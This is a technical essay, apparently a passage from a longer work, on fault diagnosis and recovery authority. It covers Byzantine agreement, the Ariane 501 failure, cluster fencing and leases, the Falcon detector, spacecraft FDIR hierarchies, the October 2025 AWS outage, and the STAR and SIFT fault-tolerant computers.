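| Computer | Readings it has | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| First healthy computer | 176, 177, 207 | 177 |
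| Second healthy computer | 7, 176, 177 | 176 |
| Faulty computer | 107, 176, 177 | 176 |

If the system then compares the outputs exactly, it diagnoses the first healthy computer as faulty because its output differs from the others. A system that tolerates small differences avoids this at first, but if the fault persists, the two healthy computers can drift apart until one exceeds the tolerance.

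To solve this, the computers exchange the values they have received. According to Butler, tolerating *f* Byzantine faults takes 3*f* + 1 fault containment regions, 2*f* + 1 separate paths between them and *f* + 1 rounds of exchange. For one fault, that means four regions, three paths and two rounds. In the first round, one region sends its reading to the other three, and in the second, these three pass on what they received. If the sender was faulty, the three receivers are healthy and all have the same three numbers, so they choose the same middle value. If one of the receivers was faulty, the others still have two correct copies out of three. The regions also need closely synchronised clocks, but they don't all have to be full computers. One design by Draper Labs used three processors and three simple relay circuits of about 50 logic gates each.

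Units can agree on a value more easily than on which unit is faulty. If B reports that A sent 207 and C reports that A sent 7, A may have sent both numbers, or B or C may be misreporting. Under Serafini and colleagues' protocol, healthy units always agree on the diagnosis and never diagnose a healthy unit as faulty, provided the faults stay within the protocol's assumptions. The protocol is guaranteed to identify only units with benign faults, whose errors every other unit can detect for itself. It can tolerate a unit that sends misleading messages, but may not identify it.

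### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes how an error the software had detected led to the loss.

Two inertial reference systems measured the rocket's orientation and movement for the on-board computer, which steered the engines. They had identical hardware and software. One was active and the other ran as a standby, so that the on-board computer could switch to it if the active unit failed.

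Both units ran a routine that aligned their instruments before launch. On the older Ariane 4, engineers had kept it running for the first part of the flight so that they could quickly restart a countdown interrupted in its last seconds, a feature they used once, in 1989. The routine served no purpose in flight, and Ariane 5 didn't need it, but it was still in the software. Ariane 5 also built up much more horizontal speed early in its flight than Ariane 4. After about 37 seconds, the routine tried to convert a 64-bit number that depended on this speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number was too large, and the software raised an exception.

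The specification required a unit to respond to every exception by reporting the failure, saving the details in memory and shutting down its processor. The standby unit did this first, and the active unit followed in the next data cycle, 72 milliseconds later, so the on-board computer had no working unit to switch to. It read the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swivelled the nozzles to their limits. The rocket turned too far into the airflow and the boosters broke away, which triggered the rocket's self-destruct system.

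The Board attributes the shutdown rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. Shutting down a unit makes sense after such a failure, because the standby is very unlikely to have the same fault at the same time. But this failure came from a design error that both units shared. The rule therefore switched off "two still healthy critical units of equipment", and they couldn't restart because the rocket's orientation is too difficult to recalculate in flight.

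In effect, the engineers had made the diagnosis when they wrote the specification, and no later evidence could change it. Yet the first shutdown was a strong clue that the diagnosis was wrong and that both exceptions had the same cause, because two random hardware failures within a tenth of a second would be an extraordinary coincidence. Even without the right diagnosis, a rule against shutting down the last working unit might have saved the flight, because the number that caused the exception was useless after lift-off. The Board suggests that the units could have continued to supply their best estimates of the rocket's orientation.

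There were other possible remedies besides better exception handling. An analysis during development had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error, and the engineers had protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they believed the values would stay within range and because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80%. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the problem. The European Space Agency's press release *Ariane 501* (1996) announced changes that included turning off the alignment routine after lift-off and no longer shutting down the processor when it detects a fault.

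### When a system can act without a diagnosis

A voter can mask a fault without any diagnosis. Butler considers this enough if the reliability requirements don't call for removing faulty units, and Pizza and colleagues make a similar exception for very short missions. On longer missions, faults accumulate. In Butler's example, four processors vote on whether to release a parachute. If two healthy processors vote yes and two faulty ones vote no, the voter may pick the wrong answer. Diagnosing and removing the first faulty processor before the second failed would have given the healthy ones a two-to-one majority.

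Another approach is to remove a unit at the first sign of trouble, test it, and put it back if it passes. This protects the system quickly and postpones the diagnosis. However, the system has less redundancy during the test, and the test may miss an intermittent fault. If the fault was transient, the system has temporarily given up a healthy unit.

Treating every error as permanent wastes working hardware. For example, a spacecraft with three spare computers and ten faults a year, nine of them transient, would run out of spares in less than four months if it discarded a computer after every fault. If it discarded only permanently faulty computers, the spares would last about three years. Pizza and colleagues report that in civil aviation and telecommunications, technicians commonly replace modules that later turn out to have no permanent fault. Treating every error as transient leaves broken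 units in service. Serafini and colleagues cite an evaluation which found that neither policy gives the best reliability.

Diagnosis takes time, and a second fault can occur before it is finished. Butler notes that if a system designed to survive two faults in succession takes too long to remove the first faulty unit, it can be less reliable than a system designed to survive only one. Acting on detection alone therefore makes sense when a delay is dangerous and the action would do little harm if the unit turned out to be healthy. Restarting one of several web servers usually meets both conditions. On Ariane 5, a delay was also dangerous, but the shutdown was irreversible and the same exception could trigger it in both units.

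## Who may order a recovery, and how the order is enforced

Suppose an online shop's database server has stopped answering queries. The monitor reports a suspected crash, but the server may only be slow. Whoever holds recovery authority can choose from several actions, which the table lists roughly in order of how much they disrupt service.

| Action | In the shop | Cost if the diagnosis is wrong | Can it be undone? |
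|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | Send the query again | Lost time and extra load, or a double charge if the first payment went through | Usually nothing to undo |
| Rollback | Return to the data saved at noon | Good orders since noon are lost, or the error returns because it is older than noon | Only if the shop kept a copy of the newer data |
| Restart | Reboot the server | An unnecessary outage and the loss of anything held only in memory | The service comes back, but the lost data doesn't |
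| Replacement | Switch to the standby server | A spare is used up, and the standby may have older data or the same bug | Usually, by switching back, which carries its own risk |
| Isolation | Cut the server off from the network and disks | The shop loses a healthy server's capacity | Usually, by reconnecting it |
| Shutdown | Close the shop | All sales stop | Yes for a shop, but not for a rocket in flight |

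Starting with the mildest recovery action causes little disruption and provides evidence for the diagnosis, but it takes time. Three retries of 5 seconds, a 30-second rollback and a two-minute restart would delay the switch to the standby by almost three minutes. A system that can't tolerate the delay has to skip steps.

Designers can also use the ladder to divide permissions. Any monitor can safely be allowed to order a retry of a read-only query. A rollback can destroy a day's customer orders, so it should have a stricter rule even though it interrupts the service less than a shutdown.

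### Orders that don't need the faulty unit's cooperation

The simplest way to stop the suspected server is to log in and tell it to shut down, but this works only if the server can still receive and carry out the command. It is under suspicion because it may not be able to. Red Hat's *Fencing*, part of the manual for the cluster software Pacemaker, allows this method for testing but never for production.

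A failed recovery order is dangerous if the system assumes it worked. ClusterLabs' *Configure Fencing* warns that an unresponsive machine may still be accessing data. If the shop promotes its standby while the old server is still running, a situation engineers call split brain, both servers may write to the same disk and corrupt the database.

Fencing prevents it by cutting off something the suspected server needs. A remotely controlled power switch can cut its electricity, or a disk controller can refuse its requests, and the server's software cannot override either. The STAR spacecraft computer also used power switches to control its units.

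The fencing device must also keep working during the fault that makes it necessary. Red Hat's manual says that the device must not rely on the cluster's own network, because it may be needed when that network fails. At least one device for each server also needs a separate power supply. Many servers have a small built-in controller that can switch them off remotely, but if the server loses power, so does the controller. The cluster then can't distinguish a server without power from one that is running behind a broken network link.

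Pacemaker doesn't move a service until the fencing device reports success. Lustre Wiki's *Lustre Server Fault Isolation with Pacemaker Node Fencing* explains that otherwise two servers might run the same service and damage its data. Waiting protects the data, but if the old server is dead and the fencing device is broken, a healthy standby stays idle and the service stays unavailable. The fencing device is therefore a single point of failure for recovery.

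The cluster also needs a rule about which servers may fence others. If a network fault splits five servers into groups of three and two, each group may treat the other as crashed. Pacemaker generally lets only a group with a quorum, normally a majority, fence servers outside it. An administrator's order is exempt from this rule. With two servers, neither has a majority after a split, and each may switch off the other. One remedy is to set unequal delays, so that an order against server 1 takes effect immediately and an order against server 2 takes effect after five seconds. Server 2 then switches off server 1 before server 1's order takes effect.

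### Permissions that expire

With a lease, the system gives a server permission to work for a limited time and keeps renewing that permission, rather than ordering the server to stop. If the database server has a 10-second lease and its connection breaks, the monitor waits 10 seconds, plus a margin for differences between the clocks, and then promotes the standby. The old server's lease has expired by then, so no message has to reach it.

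Something still has to stop the server when its lease expires. If the server's own program checks the time, a long pause can defeat the check. The program might confirm that its lease is valid, freeze for 15 seconds and then write to the disk after the lease has expired. Enforcement is stronger when it comes from outside the program. SUSE's *Configuring Node Fencing in a High Availability Cluster* describes a method that relies only on a watchdog on each machine, without a shared disk or a separate fencing command.

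Leases have two drawbacks. Recovery can't start until the lease expires, even if the server crashed one second after renewing it. And if whatever renews the leases breaks down, healthy servers lose their permissions as well.

### Falcon: making the report true

Chandra and Toueg's failure detectors are allowed to suspect healthy machines, and the programs that use them have to handle the mistakes. *Detecting failures in distributed systems with the FALCON spy network* (Leners, Wu and colleagues, 2011) describes a detector, Falcon, that prevents false reports. If Falcon suspects a crash but can't confirm it, it kills the suspected component before reporting it as down. The report is therefore always true, although Falcon may have caused the crash itself.

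Falcon monitors four layers: the application, the operating system, the software that runs virtual machines, and the network switch. A component inside each layer inspects that layer, and a component one layer below can kill it.

For an application, the lower part queries the inspector every 100 milliseconds to check whether the program is still doing useful work. If the inspector reports a problem or doesn't respond in time, the lower part looks for the program in the operating system's list of running processes. If the program is gone, Falcon reports it as down. If it is still there, Falcon has the operating system kill it and checks the list every 5 milliseconds until it disappears. Time spent waiting for the processor doesn't count towards the response time limit, so a program isn't treated as crashed just because the machine is busy.

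In Falcon, a small process in the virtual machine's operating system increments a counter every millisecond. If the counter stops, the layer below stops the virtual machine. If a whole physical machine goes silent, the switch disconnects its network port so that it can't affect other machines even if it is still running. If all these checks miss a failure, a long timeout (5 minutes in the experiments) triggers a kill at the highest layer Falcon can reach.

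The researchers injected each kind of failure 200 times on a test system of three machines. They switched off Falcon's killing when they measured detection times, so that the comparison with detectors that don't kill would be fair.

| Injected failure | Median detection time |
|---|---|
| The inspector reports that the application has failed | 75.5 ms |
| A virtual machine exits | 160 ms |
| The operating system hangs or crashes | 197–207 ms |
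| A physical machine loses its network connection | 197 ms |
| The application crashes | 369 ms |

Conventional detectors with timeouts of about 5 to 10 seconds took roughly ten times as long as Falcon to detect failures. Falcon cut ZooKeeper's median interruption after an operating system or machine crash by a factor of about six. The tests used artificial failures and a network with no added delay, so times in a real data centre could differ.

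Killing a component on a false suspicion causes a real outage. Falcon was also tested in seven situations where the system was under strain but nothing had failed, and it correctly did nothing in five. When virtual machines competed for memory, it killed a healthy one, and when traffic flooded the network, it disconnected a healthy physical machine in 4 of 15 runs. A fault in Falcon itself can also cause an outage. If the process that increments the counter crashes, Falcon treats this as an operating system crash and kills the operating system.

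Programs that use Falcon can be simpler because they can trust its reports of failure. They need one backup to survive one crash, whereas designs that tolerate false reports typically need two. But Falcon must reach the target's switch to be sure it has killed the target. If the network splits, Falcon waits until the connection returns. Leners and colleagues suggest a lease-like alternative in which the switch disconnects the machine if heartbeats from the client stop arriving. The client can then report the machine as down once the timeout has passed.

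### Levels of authority on a spacecraft

Spacecraft engineers call the whole process failure detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR). They divide authority by level so that the lowest level able to fix a problem handles it. *FDIR hierarchy* (2021) lists five levels for Solar Orbiter, a European probe that studies the Sun.

| Level | Source of the alarm | Recovery action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A unit's own tests | The unit recovers by itself |
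| 2 | The central software's checks on units and subsystems | The software reconfigures the subsystem or switches to a spare unit |
| 3 | The central software, which alerts the reconfiguration module | The module reboots the processor, or switches to the spare processor and puts the craft in survival mode |
| 4 | Hardware alarms, which go straight to the module | The module switches to the spare processor and survival mode |
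| 5 | Monitoring on the ground | Controllers carry out recovery procedures and resume normal operations |

The reconfiguration module is hardware that can replace the processor that runs the central software. At level 3, the software still detects the problem and requests help. Level 4 doesn't depend on the software, so it can work even if the software has crashed.

*FDI(R) for Satellites* (Olive, 2012) describes how recovery escalates on telecommunication satellites built by Thales Alenia Space. A higher level acts when a lower one has tried several times without success, or when the fault belongs to the higher level from the start, as a processor fault does. For example, if a gyroscope gives bad readings and can't correct them itself, the software switches to another gyroscope. If the alarms continue, the gyroscope probably wasn't the cause, so the system considers the whole subsystem and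 then the processor. The last automatic step is safe mode, in which the satellite stays under control but stops its mission.

Diagnosis becomes coarser at higher levels. At the unit level, the alarm usually identifies the faulty part. At the middle levels, the satellite may switch out the units most likely to be faulty and leave confirmation for later. The hardware at the top level does no diagnosis and always puts the satellite into safe mode. The company's Earth observation satellites use a similarly simple scheme for all faults. The satellite switches every unit to its spare, and ground staff work out what happened. Olive calls this the "half-satellite" strategy. It needs little testing before launch, but it suits only missions that can tolerate interruptions.

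Authority to override follows a similar order. The spacecraft patent *In situ method and system for autonomous fault detection, isolation and recovery* (European Patent Office, 2003) describes a module that forces safe mode if a recovery based on a wrong diagnosis risks exceeding the craft's limits. A spacecraft can also override its controllers to some extent. When Solar Orbiter enters survival mode, it deletes the commands they scheduled, so that an old plan doesn't resume in an unknown situation. Controllers can disable individual monitors, and they decide when normal operations resume.

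Ground controllers cannot order a recovery while a spacecraft is out of contact. According to Thales Alenia Space's *FDIR variability and impact on avionics* (2011), the Herschel and Planck space telescopes were required to continue their missions for 48 hours without contact if nothing major failed, and to survive for a week in any case. The limit for Solar Orbiter is 76 days, because the Sun can block communication.

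A spacecraft has one operator, so the chain of command is clear. In *SoS Fault Modelling at the Architectural Level*, Ingram, Riddle and colleagues (2014) studied an Italian emergency service made up of separately managed organisations. If an ambulance breaks down on the way to a patient, the crew may report it, or the call centre may notice that the crew isn't answering. The recovery procedure depends on which of them detects the fault. Ingram and colleagues argue that such organisations often need to agree in advance who detects a fault and who carries out the recovery.

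### When recovery makes the problem worse

Automatic recovery can cause further failures. Suppose the shop has four web servers that can each handle 100 requests a second, and customers send 300, so each server handles 75. If one fails and the system removes it, the other three run at exactly their limit. If one of these answers a health check slowly and the system removes it too, the last two receive 150 requests each. They also slow down and fail their checks, so the system removes them as well, although only one server was ever broken.

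Failover can repeat in a cycle. A server that fails under load is removed from service. With no load, it passes its next check and returns, and the load makes it fail again. Each change takes work and may disrupt servers that were working normally.

A rate cap limits how many units the system may remove in a given time. With a cap of one removal every ten minutes, the shop would still have three servers when an engineer first looked at the problem. But if an entire rack lost power, the system would keep sending requests to dead servers for much longer than it would without the cap.

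A minimum healthy capacity limits how many servers can be removed in total, rather than how quickly. With a minimum of three servers, the system would refuse the second removal. This could be the better choice even if that server really were broken. A third of the requests would fail, but the other two servers would stay within their capacity of 100 each and keep working. Without the minimum, they would have to handle all 300 requests and might both collapse. When most servers seem to fail at once, the cause may well be the checker or something the servers share, and removing them won't help.

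Human confirmation adds a fresh look at the evidence, but a person is too slow to approve each of Falcon's sub-second decisions. Human confirmation is better suited to actions that are rare, drastic or hard to undo.

Spacecraft also need a point at which automatic recovery stops. Solar Orbiter keeps a health record for every unit so that it doesn't switch back to one that has already failed. After repeated alarms, true or false, it loads a "last chance" configuration with as little equipment as possible, mostly spare units. It then disables its own fault recovery, because another automatic change could undo the configuration that ground controllers expect to find.

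### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* describes a failure in which several automatic recovery systems interfered with one another. AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business, and DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October and lasted until 2:20 p.m. the next day.

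The failure started in the system that maintains DynamoDB's network addresses. One component, the Planner, monitored the load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, and wrote plans for directing traffic to them. Three independent copies of another component, the Enactor, applied the plans. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied.

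That night one Enactor was unusually slow. While it worked through an old plan, another applied a much newer one and began deleting outdated plans. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with the old one, because it relied on a check made much earlier. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now active, and with it every address for DynamoDB in the region. No Enactor could repair the resulting state. Running three Enactors protected AWS against the loss of one, but not against an order that had expired by the time it took effect. Repeating the check just before each change would probably have prevented the error.

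Engineers identified the problem at 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25, but by then a second problem had developed. AWS manages its physical servers through leases, and renewing them required DynamoDB. Customers' existing virtual machines kept running, but AWS couldn't start new ones on servers whose leases had expired. When DynamoDB returned, the lease management system had so many leases to renew that they timed out before it finished, creating more work. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited incoming requests and began restarting selected machines in the lease management system, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again.

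New virtual machines could now start, but a backlog delayed their network settings. The health checks for AWS's Network Load Balancer tested some of them before the settings arrived. Checks failed even though the load balancer's machines and the servers behind them were healthy. The system removed these machines and servers from service, put them back after the next successful check, and removed them again. This extra work slowed the checking system, and the delays triggered automatic failover away from entire availability zones (separate groups of data centres). Some applications then had too little capacity, and customers' connections failed.

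Monitoring detected this at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 engineers disabled automatic failover. This returned all healthy capacity to service and ended the connection errors. They turned failover back on at 2:09 p.m., after the virtual machine service had recovered. By removing working equipment, the health checks prolonged an outage they hadn't started.

In two other services, automation began replacing machines without making sure that replacements were available. Failed health checks caused AWS to terminate machines used by Lambda, which runs customers' programs on demand, while AWS was having trouble starting replacements. Redshift, a data analysis service, tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired and left some databases unusable while it waited for new ones.

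AWS announced that it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks trigger a failover between zones. It also disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the timing error and added protection against wrong plans. The capacity limit is sensible because it works even if the next false alarms have a different cause.

### Should stopping be easier than restarting?

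Many systems can stop something automatically on weak evidence but require a person to restart it. When Pacemaker cuts a server off from the network or a shared disk, an administrator should investigate and correct the problem before the server rejoins, according to Red Hat's manual. A satellite can enter safe mode by itself, but ground operators return it to its mission. Industrial trip systems often follow the same principle, which could also be used to decide who may restart an AI agent.

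One argument for this is that stopping a system requires less knowledge than restarting it. A sign that something seems to be wrong is enough to justify a stop, but a safe restart requires evidence that the cause is gone, which usually means a diagnosis. Stopping is also more urgent, because damage may grow while a faulty system runs, and a stopped one can often wait. Finally, a mistaken stop usually just interrupts some service, while a mistaken restart may repeat the original damage.

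The number of approvals required can differ between stopping a system and restarting it. Suppose three independent monitors each miss 10% of dangerous faults. If any one of them can stop the system, it continues only when all three miss the fault, which happens in 0.1% of cases. If all three had to agree, they would fail to stop it in 27% of cases. For restarting, suppose each monitor wrongly clears a faulty system 10% of the time. Requiring all three approvals instead of any one then reduces the risk of a bad restart from 27% to 0.1%. Both 0.1% figures assume independence and would be much higher if the monitors shared a blind spot. Letting any monitor stop the system also adds their false trips together, so if each causes one a year, the system stops unnecessarily about three times a year.

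The AWS outage shows that the rule should not be applied everywhere. A stricter test for returning servers to service would have made them switch in and out less often, but it would also have kept healthy servers out for longer when the problem was a lack of capacity. Removing many servers from a group needs a stricter rule than removing one, which is safe when the group is large.

Stopping can also be dangerous. Airbus' *AOCS/GNC Autonomy & FDIR* (2019) lists orbit insertion, landing and rendezvous among the critical phases for spacecraft, and cites a need to keep operating even after critical failures. A probe that shuts down its engine to wait for instructions during orbit insertion may fly past the planet, and restarting the engine later cannot correct that. Even in survival mode, Solar Orbiter has to keep its heat shield pointed at the Sun, so its safe state requires working sensors,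 software and thrusters.

In such cases the designer has to identify the least dangerous action for each phase and make it the easiest to order. Before an engine burn, that may be cancelling the burn. Halfway through, it may be continuing on the spare computer and postponing all but the most urgent repairs. A monitor allowed to stop the craft at any time would have to determine which phase the craft is in, and it could also get that wrong.

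## Two early designs: a hardware repair processor and replicated software

Two research computers of the 1960s and 1970s assigned detection, diagnosis and recovery in nearly opposite ways. The STAR (Self-Testing And Repairing) computer, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), used a special hardware unit for all three jobs. SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance), from the research institute SRI International, used programs running on ordinary computers. Both had to run without human repair, STAR for ten years or more on the way to the outer planets and SIFT for a ten-hour flight.

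### Why STAR had a repair processor

Earlier space computers masked their faults. *Design Methods for Fault-Tolerant Navigation Computers* (Avizienis, 1969) explains that the Saturn V rocket's guidance computer tripled its logic circuits and voted on their outputs. That computer had to last 250 hours, whereas on a ten-year mission triplication would draw power for three copies throughout, and two failures in the same triplet could end the mission. *The STAR (Self-Testing And Repairing) Computer* (Avizienis, Gilley and colleagues, 1971) cites early calculations in which triplication less than doubled a computer's average life, while unpowered spares extended it at least tenfold.

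Those calculations used idealised models. A spare helps only if a monitor reliably detects the fault and switches the spare in. Avizienis, who later co-wrote the 2004 taxonomy of faults, errors and failures, called this monitor the "hard core". He thought the lack of a good enough one was the main reason aerospace computers didn't yet use spares this way.

STAR was a laboratory machine built to test whether such a monitor was practical. It ran its first short program on 24 March 1969. Its designers divided the computer into replaceable units for control, arithmetic, logic, memory and input/output, each with its own spares. The units exchanged 32-bit words, four bits at a time, over two shared sets of wires called buses. A test-and-repair processor monitored both buses.

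### A residue check by hand

Every number in STAR carried a four-bit check digit, equal to 15 minus the remainder from dividing the number by 15. The number 100 leaves a remainder of 10, so its check digit is 5.

The test-and-repair processor could verify this without division, by adding up each word's four-bit groups as they passed along the bus. In binary, 100 is 0110 0100, so its groups have the values 6 and 4. With the check digit, 5, they add up to 15. The groups of any correct word add up to a multiple of 15, because 16, the step in value from one group to the next, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15. Whenever the sum went above 15, the checking circuit subtracted 16 and added 1, so a correct word always ended at 15, or 1111 in binary. If the last bit of 100 flips, the groups are 6, 5 and 5. They add up to 16, which the circuit turns into 1 instead of 15, revealing the error.

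The code also checks arithmetic. The numbers 37 and 100 have the check digits 8 and 5. Adding the numbers gives 137, and adding their check digits gives 13, which is the correct check digit for 137. A wrong total would usually have a different check digit, so STAR didn't need a second arithmetic processor to check the first.

The check misses some double errors. If 0110 0100 becomes 0100 0110, the number changes from 100 to 70, but the groups still add up to 10, so the check digit still matches. The check always detects errors caused by a single bus wire stuck at 0 or 1, because the wire changes each affected group by the same amount in the same direction. With at most eight groups in a word, those changes can't add up to a multiple of 15.

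Logical operations don't preserve the code because they treat each bit separately. STAR therefore ran two copies of the logic processor and compared their outputs. Instructions used a different code, in which each group of four bits in the operation part had to contain exactly two 1s.

### Finding the unit that sent a bad word

A failed residue check shows that a word is wrong but not which unit damaged it. A unit can also send a correctly coded word at the wrong time, or send nothing.

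Each unit sent the test-and-repair processor short status messages at fixed times. These messages indicated whether the unit had just put something on the bus, whether it had finished an operation, whether the word on the bus differed from its own output, and whether its internal circuits had detected a fault. The test-and-repair processor had access to the current instruction, so it could predict which messages each unit should send.

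Suppose the instruction calls for the arithmetic processor to send a result, and the word on the bus fails its residue check. If only the arithmetic processor reports output, it is probably faulty. If a memory unit also reports output, the memory transmitted out of turn and its bits mixed with the result. The garbled word alone could not show this. Avizienis and colleagues considered the check on output the most critical of the status checks. A missing message also counted as a fault. To catch faults in the messages, each unit had two copies of the circuits that produced them.

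In most cases this comparison could trace an error to one unit. The comparison needed little extra hardware, partly because the check digits used only 4 of every 32 bits. The designers estimated that self-testing made each unit about one-seventh more complex.

### From a repeated program to a new unit

The test-and-repair processor had a test section and a recovery section. The test section checked the words, predicted the messages and located faults. When it found an error, it stopped the machine and passed the details to the recovery section.

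The recovery section kept the address of a rollback point in the program. After a fault, it reset all the powered units and sent an instruction to resume from that address. If the same unit produced another fault, the recovery section switched off that unit, switched on a spare, and resumed from the rollback point. Experimenters could set how many times the machine retried before it replaced a unit. If the test section couldn't locate the fault, or the power had failed briefly, the recovery section used a wired-in "disaster restart" that began with all the other units switched off.

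Switching off the faulty unit's power enforced the order without the unit's cooperation, as cutting power to a suspected server does. The unit stayed connected to the buses, but without power it could send only zeros, which didn't disturb the other units' signals. Switching off the power needed one switch per unit, while disconnecting the data lines would have needed many.

Software did some of the recovery work. Programs had to set the rollback points, after saving the data they would need in two separate memory units. They also had to ensure that rerunning a segment didn't repeat an action that must happen only once, such as firing a thruster. When a memory unit failed, a program had to load data into its replacement.

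### Who repairs the repair processor?

Three copies of the test-and-repair processor ran at all times, with two more on standby as spares. An order took effect if at least two of the five copies issued it, which meant a majority of the three running copies. For orders to replace a unit, the vote took place in the magnetic power switch itself, whose control windings responded only when they received enough signals at once, so there was no separate voter that could fail between the order and the switch.

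If one copy disagreed with the other two, the machine first tried to reset that copy's internal state to match theirs. If that failed, the machine replaced the copy with a spare. In the procedure Avizienis had described in 1969, the machine instead replaced the disagreeing copy at once and kept it as a spare, in case the fault had been transient. The later procedure avoided replacing a copy that a reset could fix, but left the suspect copy in place during the reset.

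Dividing the processor into a test section and a recovery section gave little protection by itself. Both sections were in the same unit, so a fault in the test section could make that copy's recovery section order the wrong replacement. The protection came from the other two copies, which would outvote the faulty one unless all three shared a design error. The designers kept the processor as simple as they could, mainly because three copies had to run all the time, but simplicity also reduces the risk of a shared design error.

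JPL also designed a version for a proposed spacecraft to the outer planets. It was limited to 40 pounds and 40 watts, and it needed a 95% chance of surviving 100,000 hours (more than eleven years). No single internal fault was allowed to be catastrophic to the mission. The designers removed the arithmetic processor to save weight and power, but kept all the self-testing and repair functions.

### SIFT: fault tolerance in software

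In the 1970s NASA was studying airliners that would save fuel by having very little natural stability. A computer would have to keep such an aircraft under control at all times, so the computer's failure rate had to be below one per billion hours.

SRI's design handled fault tolerance in software. In *Design Study of Software-Implemented Fault-Tolerance (SIFT) Computer* (1982), a report on work from 1975 and 1976, Wensley, Goldberg and colleagues concede that hardware mechanisms are fast and economical, but object that they can handle only certain kinds of faults and are hard to change later. SIFT used off-the-shelf computers, each with its own memory, and needed special hardware only for the buses and their connections.

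That hardware allowed a processor to read any other processor's memory but write only to its own. A faulty processor could therefore corrupt its own data but not another processor's. To avoid using corrupted data, a healthy processor read each critical value from three processors over three different buses and took the majority. Each unit also controlled its own operation and stopped waiting for a signal after a time limit, so a missing signal couldn't hang it.

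SIFT ran its work as short tasks repeated at fixed rates. Its processors voted only on the inputs to each repetition, which kept bus traffic low. The copies of a task didn't have to run in lockstep, and their clocks could differ by up to 50 microseconds. A brief electrical disturbance would probably catch the copies at different points in the program, so it was less likely to cause the same error in all of them.

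### One error through six steps

Suppose SIFT has five processors, and processors 1, 2 and 3 each calculate the angle for a control surface. Processor 4 needs the result and reads 12, 12 and 19 degrees. The table follows the error through the steps that *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes.

| Step | Program | What happens | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voter and error handler on processor 4 | The voter uses 12. The error handler records an error against processor 3 and the bus that carried the 19 | Detection |
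| 2 | Error reporter on processor 4 | After several such errors, it reports processor 3 as faulty | Preliminary diagnosis |
| 3 | Global executive, in three copies on different processors | Each copy reads the reports of all processors over three buses and votes on what it has read | Collecting the evidence |
| 4 | Global executive | It decides that processor 3 has failed and issues a new allocation of tasks | Diagnosis and recovery order |
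| 5 | Local reconfiguration task on every processor | It reads the order from all three copies of the global executive and accepts the majority version | Checking the order |
| 6 | Local reconfiguration task | It changes its processor's schedule, and processor 5 takes over the calculation | Recovery |

Processor 5 can start quickly because its memory already holds the program for the calculation. The pilots wouldn't notice anything, since the vote in step 1 had already masked the error.

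The error reporter in step 2 uses a table of error counts for each combination of processor and bus. If processor 4 has recorded too many errors from processor 3 over every bus, the reporter attributes them to processor 3. If the errors occur only over bus 2, and other processors' data arrive correctly over that bus, it attributes them to the connection between bus 2 and processor 3. If everything that arrives over bus 2 is wrong, the fault may be in the bus or in processor 4's connection to it. Processor 4 can't distinguish these two cases, but the global executive can, by checking whether other processors have the same problem.

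Processor 4 can stop using a suspect bus immediately, without permission, because this affects only its own reading. The global executive decides whether to take away a processor's tasks, because that affects the whole aircraft.

### Two accusers

The global executive declares a processor or bus faulty only if at least two processors report it. This prevents a single faulty processor from getting a healthy one removed by falsely reporting it. Wensley and colleagues state that this procedure can never declare a healthy unit faulty when the system has only one faulty unit.

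The drawback is that a faulty processor may escape diagnosis. If processor p sends wrong results only to processor q, only q reports p, and the global executive can't determine which of the two is faulty. Units that test one another have the same difficulty with inconsistent faults. SIFT can assign both processors diagnostic tasks and wait for more evidence. In the meantime, q still gets the right value because it also reads two correct copies.

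That makes the delay tolerable, but it reduces SIFT's safety margin. If another processor that supplies q with data now fails, q may no longer have a majority of correct copies. Two faulty processors could also accuse the same healthy one, and the rule would remove it.

SIFT has no power switches for removing a faulty processor, so the healthy processors stop reading from any processor that the global executive has judged faulty. The removed processor may ignore the new schedule and keep calculating, but according to the design study, the worst effect is a slight extra load on the buses. This works inside the computer because data move only when another processor reads them. It doesn't work for a faulty input/output processor connected directly to a control surface. Wensley and colleagues rely on redundancy outside the computer for that case, such as several actuators for the same surface.

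### Counting failures, detections and repairs separately

To estimate SIFT's reliability, its designers described its state with three numbers, (h, d, f). Here f is the number of processors that have failed, d is the number of failures the system has detected, and h is the number of detected failures it has handled by reassigning tasks. The system can't detect a failure before it happens or handle one before detecting it, so h ≤ d ≤ f.

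One failure in a healthy system moves it from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1). Detecting the failure moves it to (0, 1, 1), and the new schedule moves it to (1, 1, 1). Four of the five processors are healthy in each of the last three states, so these states have the same count of healthy processors even though their safety differs greatly. In (0, 0, 1), some tasks have only two good copies, and another failure could leave them without a majority. In (1, 1, 1), every task has three good copies again.

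Wensley and colleagues counted any second failure during reconfiguration as a failure of the whole SIFT system, rather than trying to prove that SIFT could survive it. They aimed to make reconfiguration fast enough for such failures to be very rare. They estimated that a processor would fail once in 10,000 hours. With five processors, the chance of a failure during a ten-hour flight is therefore about 0.5%. If reconfiguration takes one second, the chance that one of the remaining four fails during that second is about one in 9 million. The chance of both happening is about 6 in 10 billion per flight.

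The target failure risk of one in a billion per hour allows 100 in 10 billion for a ten-hour flight, so reconfiguring in one second is fast enough. If reconfiguration took a minute, the risk would be 60 times as high, about 330 in 10 billion, and SIFT would miss its target however well it detected faults. The designers' calculation left out the risk of a second failure before the first is detected, which they expected to add a risk of about the same size.

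### What remained critical

| | STAR | SIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Residue checks and status messages | Votes on the inputs to each task |
| Diagnosis | Test section of the repair processor | Error tables on each processor, then the global executive |
| Who may order a replacement | At least two copies of the repair processor | A majority of the global executive's copies |
| How the order takes effect | A power switch | Healthy processors stop reading from the faulty one |
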